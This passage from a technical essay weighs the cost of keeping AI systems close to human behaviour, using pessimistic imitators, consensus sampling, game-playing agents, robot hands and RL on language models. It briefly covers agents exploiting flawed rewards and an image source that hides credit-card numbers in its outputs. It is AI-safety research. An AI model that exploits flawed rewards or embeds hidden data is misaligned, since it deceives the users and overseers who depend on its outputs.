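$$\pi^p(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in M(h)}\nu(a\mid h)\;\le\;\pi^u(a\mid h)\qquad\text{if }\pi^u\in M(h)$$

The inequality holds because the user's true policy is on the list, so the lowest probability given by any policy on the list can't be higher than the user's. Lowering the base probabilities can only increase a policy's KL divergence from them. So every policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the user, which an ordinary predictor doesn't guarantee. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

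Safety depends on the true policy staying on the list. If Hypothesis 1 is true but drops off, the imitator in the table steals 5% of the time and never asks. To decide what stays, the imitator ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If the true policy has prior probability w and α is less than δw, the true policy stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If w is one in a million and the tolerated failure rate δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million.

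The designers therefore need a set of hypotheses that includes the user's exact policy, and a fair idea of that policy's prior probability, w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results. They can't offer general guidance on estimating w, and they expect that in many realistic settings no hypothesis will match the demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough if it also gives bad events a low probability, but they leave that for others to prove.

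### How often it has to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature always, two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. This gives about half a million hypotheses about the travel agent, one of which is true. A client quits after finding strong evidence that the choices no longer match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the travel agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at roughly 12,300 steps per run, so the travel agent made only about 4% of the choices herself.

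The theorem on requests is much less encouraging about the numbers. If θ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\;\le\;|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer, though they need never stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the AI would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps, and about once every 1,000 steps by the end. But the bound can be enormous. With two actions, w at 1% and α at one in 10,000, it is nearly five quadrillion, so the theorem allows an imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone would run it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence on w disappointing. They suggest letting the user act alone for a while first, which usually greatly raises the probability of the true policy, unless most of the hypotheses behave almost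 identically at the start.

Requests also weaken the protection slightly at each step, because the user makes mistakes when she answers them. At a step where the imitator asks with probability θ, the total chance of any action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if she acted alone. If θ is 10% for 100 steps, these factors multiply to nearly 14,000 in the worst case. A sequence of actions she would never take still has a probability of zero, but one she would take once in a million times could happen up to 1.4% of the time.

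For a language model, even rare requests for help would be awkward. If it asked for help on 1% of tokens, it would finish a 100-token answer without asking only 37% of the time. And if two serious hypotheses had no action in common, the imitator would give every action a probability of zero. An optimizer constrained to stay close to the imitator would have an infinite KL divergence from it whatever action it took. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the optimizer to decline to act, and would ideally have it ask a human.

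*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a forum essay, discusses a related design in which an adversary picks the least favourable model of the world that still fits the data, and the agent trains inside it. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act. *Safety cases for Pessimism* recommends being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and neutral about far-fetched ones. An imitator could ask far less often by doing the same, taking the minimum for payments and an ordinary average for the wording of a reminder. But the designers would have to list the dangerous actions in advance, and avoiding that was one attraction of staying close to the user.

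### Attempts at a version that runs

Cohen and colleagues did not test their remedy, because nobody knows how to compute it, or approximate it faithfully, for a realistic set of hypotheses. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might stand in for that set, but are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. There still appears to be no tractable version of the imitator, though several later methods use the same idea of acting only where models agree.

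The closest method is in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). It starts with k models, of which s are safe, though nobody knows which. It picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average over all k models. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains. The risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

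With s and R both set to 1, consensus sampling produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, applied to a whole answer instead of a single step. Taking the minimum is therefore easy once the models exist, but obtaining a set of models that includes the right one is hard. Consensus sampling has a weaker requirement here, because a model counts as safe if it rarely produces harmful outputs, even if it resembles no actual user.

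Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4. They describe this as a sanity check, because the source that hid the numbers gave its own pictures a probability of 1 and everything else 0, which made it easy to detect. They also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. The method might therefore abstain nearly every time on long answers.

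*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble for a different task, learning from people's preferences between answers. It trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them by a worst-case rule that favours agreement. The method doesn't involve imitation or requests for help, but it shows that some forms of pessimism are practical to compute.

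Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study an imitator that can stop. It learns from an expert's recorded actions in one environment and then has to work in another, where it has seen the situations the expert gets into but not what the expert does in them. For example, a car that learned to drive on dry roads might have to drive in snow. The imitator follows one policy that fits the data and stops the first time that policy disagrees with any of a small set of others that also fit, which the paper calls validators.

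A small set of validators is enough because they are interchangeable with any other policy drawn at random from the same source. With 19 validators and one further policy, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to object, so the chance that the further policy objects before all the validators is at most 5%. Goel and colleagues extend this to a guarantee that holds whichever policy is the expert's. When the expert and the candidate policies are deterministic, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and it doesn't depend on the length of the task if the total loss from mistakes is limited. The guarantees weaken only gradually if no candidate matches the expert exactly, a case that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda left open. But they cover only average loss, and missing one in 20 dangerous disagreements would be far too high a rate if a single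 miss could ruin the user.

Ebtekar and Cohen avoid the problem of modelling the user because their Golden Handcuffs agent doesn't imitate her, but their results are also purely theoretical so far.

### The limit that better prediction can't remove

A perfect model of the user would solve the problem of simple behaviour in new situations, but the AI still couldn't do anything she would never do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any method of preventing radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman intelligence, and they claim to offer a path only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives some evidence that the loss can be serious even when the designers know a safe policy exactly. The paper tested penalties for departing from such a policy, with ten random seeds and two measures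 of divergence. Where the best behaviour differed a lot from the safe policy, often no penalty was both strong enough to prevent exploitation of the flawed reward and weak enough to permit the real improvements.

One reader in the forum discussion objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another answered that if people can extend their past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend their idea of normal behaviour too. The first reader thought that rewards extend further than ideas of normal behaviour, because somebody might reasonably reward an AI for winning a chess game or curing malaria even if the intermediate steps made no sense as things that person would do. This seems right for chess, where anyone can check who won. A cure for malaria is also fairly easy to recognize, but its side effects may not be, and the user's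 habits would offer little guidance about steps she had never considered. An imitator that asks for help would have to ask her about those steps, and the same reader wondered what its questions would look like.

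## How large the price is in games and language models

Researchers would need to know the user's policy and the true value of every outcome to measure the price of safety directly. Games come fairly close, because they have exact scores and websites have recorded millions of human moves. Games also avoid a bias in Carey's experiments and the MONA tests, where deliberately flawed scores favoured the restricted agent. But most people who build human-like players want better opponents, teammates or models of people, so their experiments only partly match the restriction.

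### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known example of a strong action that people would hardly ever take. Google DeepMind's short history of the program, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, this estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games how likely people are to play each move. AlphaGo used this network to steer its search towards human-like moves, so the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability, as the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out.

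If the figure is right, a quantilizer that sampled from this network would need a φ of 1 in 10,000 or less to play the move every time, and a φ that small would limit harm only weakly.

Lee won the fourth game with the help of his Move 78, which Google DeepMind also says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. So a model of human play can give a tiny probability to a move that a particular human finds. The network had learned from many players and predicted their moves without looking ahead, and Lee was better than nearly all of them. An AI restricted by a model of typical players would lose more playing strength than one restricted by Lee's own policy.

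A single move doesn't show how much weaker AlphaGo would have been without it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares it with a player whose network had the same design but learned from human games. That network predicted human moves better, yet AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within a day of starting to learn. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

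The 100–0 score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the program had also changed in other ways. Silver and colleagues found that two improvements to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent, because it had the same algorithm and architecture but used human data and features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. AlphaGo Master could still play moves no human would consider, so its defeat shows a disadvantage of learning from people but doesn't measure how much worse a program would play if it were limited to what people would do.

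### Search that stays close to human moves

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried to keep a program near human play while making it stronger. They began with networks that imitate people at chess and Go, and added a search that looks ahead from the moves the network considers likely. This kind of search approximately solves

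$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

where τ is the human model's policy, Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, and λ sets how strongly the search holds to human play. The table gives the share of positions in which each program's favourite move was the one a human had played.

| Players to predict | Human model alone | Best search setting | Setting with the weakest pull towards human play |
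|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Some search settings predicted people's moves better than the human model did and also won over 90% of games against it, a lead of more than 380 Elo points. Search probably improves both because people look ahead and the imitating network doesn't. The chess network trained on players rated about 1900 plays hundreds of points below them, so much of the strength that search adds may be strength the humans already had.

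We can't calculate a price from these results because Jacob and colleagues didn't play their programs against people or against an unrestricted engine. The results do show that an imitator can be a poor model of the user. If an AI takes its base distribution from a network that plays worse than the user does, part of its loss comes from the network's mistakes, and a better model of the user would remove that part.

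The formula also reverses the order of the KL divergence used in the KL budget defined earlier, so it penalizes rare moves much less. Suppose a program plays a 1-in-10,000 move half the time and otherwise follows the human model. The divergence is about 0.7 with the human policy first, as in the formula, and about 3.9 with the program's policy first, as in the budget. A search of this kind can therefore often play a move that humans almost never play, with only a small penalty, if the move's estimated value is high enough.

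Models of human chess players have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in a test of 884,049 positions, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system. Monroe and colleagues also used the same network design in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Leela gained over 100 Elo points and beat Stockfish, usually considered the strongest engine, in several tournaments. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. The design serves both goals, but they trained separate networks, one to imitate people and the other to imitate a powerful engine, so the results don't show whether playing like a human makes a network weaker.

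*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3 with Stockfish's search to predict moves in blitz games by players rated over 3000. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, and control experiments indicated that the gain came from the search rather than from extra data. A similar method worked in Go. A model that only recognizes patterns therefore underestimates how likely players at this level are to play moves they find by calculating. An AI with a search-based model of an expert could justify more of the expert's good moves, so its price of safety would be lower. But accuracy on the most likely move is weak evidence of how well the model estimates the probabilities of very rare moves, and the protection depends on those estimates.

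### When the other players are people

Closeness to human play can also be an advantage in itself. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Each player writes orders for all their armies and fleets, and then everyone reveals their orders at once. Success usually requires cooperation, but in the version these researchers used, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

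In Diplomacy, a unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with five units has about 12 million possible combinations. Jacob and colleagues built an agent that considered at most 30 of these, all among the most likely under a model of human players, and chose from them. This is in effect a threshold rule, and among the closest to the restriction of all the game experiments. Within that set, they also added a KL penalty for departing from human play, this time with the agent's policy as the first argument of the divergence.

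In a seven-player game, an equal share of the points is about 14.3%. Playing in a pool of different programs, the agent with a mild penalty averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9% for pure imitation. With a stronger penalty, the agent predicted human orders as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of it. Optimizing among plausible actions can therefore raise scores considerably. We don't know how much the agent lost by ignoring the other 12 million combinations, because the unpenalized search ignored them too.

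Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, later trained agents by self-play with a similar penalty. They held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. The results below are for the 43 participants, human or agent, who played at least five games.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
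|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, held close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, held less closely | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitations of humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

DORA's method had been superhuman in a two-player version of the game. With seven players, it learned conventions that people don't follow and scored slightly less than an equal share, while the agents held closer to human play won. The price of safety can't be negative, because an unrestricted agent could always play exactly as Diplodocus does. It looks negative here only because DORA isn't the best unrestricted policy.

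BRBot's results suggest that a good model of the other players may matter more than behaving like them. BRBot had no penalty for playing strangely, but it learned against imitations of humans. It scored ten points more than DORA, and its score is within the margin of error of the Diplodocus agents' scores. Diplodocus played with only a very small penalty and chose among moves proposed by a network that self-play had changed, so it was much freer than the earlier agent. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus outperforms the best humans.

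### Always playing the likeliest move

An AI can outperform its users without any score to optimize. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue text records of chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks were given the moves, but no picture of the board or statement of the rules.

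The researchers then varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a network favors its most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. At 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

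The improvement comes from averaging out the players' mistakes. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A network that copies them also plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always chooses the most likely move plays the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1 a perfect copy can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards. A low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most likely move does.

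If players share a mistake, the method makes it more frequent. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the network falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 network failed because better players' errors are less varied. They found less variety in the moves of higher-rated groups, but could measure this only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and endgames. Jacob and colleagues report a similar pattern in the Maia networks. The weakest network outplayed the people it imitated, while the strongest played worse than the people it imitated in most kinds of game.

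Lowering the temperature helped in a few important positions rather than throughout the game. For the 1000 network, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by over five in some positions. The network played Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

Always playing the move a human was most likely to make closely matches the restriction. It satisfies a support rule and any reasonable threshold on single moves, but not a ratio cap on the whole game, though in chess this does no harm. If the most likely move typically has a probability of 0.3, always choosing it makes a particular 38-move sequence about 10²⁰ times as likely as it would be in human play.

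The method also assumes that a user's most likely action is her best, which is false in the shopkeeper's case. And a chess rating of about 1500 is still far below those of the strongest humans, who are rated around 3000. If the ratings were on the same scale, a 1500-rated player would expect to score about one point in 5,600 games against such an opponent, so almost all of the price of safety would remain. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond those of a human expert.

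### A robot hand with human movements

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) came much closer to a direct comparison. They trained agents to control a simulated robot hand on four tasks, with and without a restriction to human-like movements. The restricted agents chose from a small set of short movement sequences. A network had learned these from human demonstrations, and it adapted each one to the hand's current position. An agent picked a sequence, carried out all nine of its actions and then picked again.

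The best unrestricted method was RLPD, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses recorded data. The table lists its success rates and the spread between runs.

| Task | RLPD, unrestricted | RLPD, human movements only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Hammer a nail | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.56 ± 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Twirl a pen | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.20 |
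| Move a ball | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

In the hammering task, the unrestricted agent succeeded every time, and the restricted one succeeded not much more than half the time, with large differences between runs. This makes it hard to accept, for hammering, Guo and colleagues' claim that they improved human-likeness without significantly sacrificing success. In the door task, the restriction barely reduced success, though the agents behaved quite differently. The unrestricted agent pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without gripping it, while the restricted agent held the handle, turned it and pulled.

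Two weaker algorithms did better under the restriction, with average success rising from 0.14 to 0.39 for one and from 0.19 to 0.28 for the other. They had struggled to find good actions among all possible movements, and a short list of useful ones made the search easier. A restriction can thus help a poor learner even if it lowers the best achievable performance. The loss in performance from a restriction therefore appears smaller when the unrestricted agent used for comparison is weaker.

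The average difference of 0.16 doesn't come only from requiring human-like behaviour either. The learned set may leave out movements that the human demonstrators made, and an agent that has to finish nine actions before it can react will sometimes react too late. However, average success was 0.52 with nine-action sequences and only 0.25 with single actions. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning over longer stretches. The agents could combine sequences freely, so even the restricted agents could follow plans that no demonstrator would have followed.

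People found the restricted agent's movements more human. Nineteen evaluators watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought was human. They picked the restricted RLPD agent 39% of the time and the unrestricted one 24% of the time. They would have picked an agent indistinguishable from a human about 50% of the time. In a separate ranking of human-likeness, the restricted agent won 71% of its comparisons and the human demonstrations won 74%.

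Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, loosened the restriction where people seem unsure. A human operator takes over from a real robot when it makes mistakes, and the robot learns to satisfy

$$\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

where π(s) is its action in situation s, β(s) is the operator's average action there, σ measures how much her actions vary, and κ sets the tolerance. Where the operator always does much the same thing, the robot stays close to her. Where her actions are inconsistent, it can look for something better.

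One task was to pick up a decorative knot and hang it on a small hook, which the operator found fiddly. In 15 trials, the robot succeeded every time, pure imitation succeeded 53% of the time, and two other reinforcement learning methods never succeeded. On the task of closing a bin, Zhao and colleagues also trained the robot without the pull towards the operator. It reached similar performance about 13 minutes later, so the pull sped up learning and doesn't seem to have reduced final performance.

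The formula has a weakness as a safety rule because it gives the robot more freedom whenever the operator's actions vary, whatever the reason. Her actions might vary because several methods work equally well, or because she is struggling with something delicate, which may well be when an unfamiliar movement is most dangerous. The constraint was also an adjustable penalty in training, so the robot could break it.

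### Does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its base?

A base language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, so its outputs are roughly what people might write. Reinforcement learning then trains it to produce answers that score well, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. If this training only makes the model more likely to give answers it already gives sometimes, much of the benefit should be available to an AI that stays near human text, but if the training creates new abilities, such an AI would lack them.

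Asking whether an answer is in the base model's support doesn't settle this, because language models give every possible string of text some probability above zero. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

An answer that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,000 of about 63%.

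Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the test and the base model solves 2%. With 46 or more attempts, the base model is ahead, and with 256 it solves over 99%. The training has made the model much more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

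Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a smaller base model solved four that its trained version missed in 1,024 attempts, and the trained version solved none that the base model missed.

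Lucky guesses can inflate such figures. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found at least one sound derivation by the base model for most of the hard problems they examined. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the answers its trained version wrote.

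This is encouraging for an AI restricted to plausible outputs. If somebody could check answers perfectly, drawing 1,024 samples from the base model and returning a correct one would match or beat the trained model on those problems. But as with any best-of-n method, the average harm could be up to 1,024 times the base model's, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a reliable checker. The evidence about probabilities is also weaker than it looks, because a KL divergence of only 0.05 per token adds up to 100 over an answer of 2,000 tokens. In the Mixtral experiment, a total KL divergence of 20 was enough to produce a teacher that said nothing.

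*The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so it can't strengthen a correct answer that never appears. If the base model solves a problem once in ten million attempts and training samples 16,000 attempts, the chance of even one success is about 0.16%. In the paper's experiments, training usually improved accuracy on single attempts, but with many attempts per problem, the models generally lost more correct answers than they gained.

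The argument is sound if the chance of success stays at one in ten million during training, but practice on easier problems could raise that chance. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, much longer than was usual at the time. They reported average gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles on single attempts. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most on tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

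*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) gives a simple example of how this can happen. The researchers taught a model a set of text-editing functions with meaningless names, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in succession. The model gained a new ability to chain the functions it knew, including in longer combinations than it had practised. Ordinary training on the same kind of data did not have this effect.

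The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of problem, which base models can already solve sometimes and training mainly helps them solve more often. *ProRL* included artificial puzzles that are rare in ordinary text, where training has more room to produce something new. Its starting model is also an awkward stand-in for human writing, because it had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

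*ProRL* penalized KL divergence from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. Each penalty therefore measured only the change since the last replacement, and nothing limited the total change, just as with repeated quantilization. So even if long training does create new abilities, *ProRL*'s results are not evidence that a model could acquire them under a fixed limit.

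In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, so starting from human text doesn't limit a system to human ability. These proofs don't measure the price of safety, because nobody restricted the systems to steps a human would plausibly take. As with the 20-step plan, the price would also depend on whether the rule applied to each line of a proof or to the whole proof.
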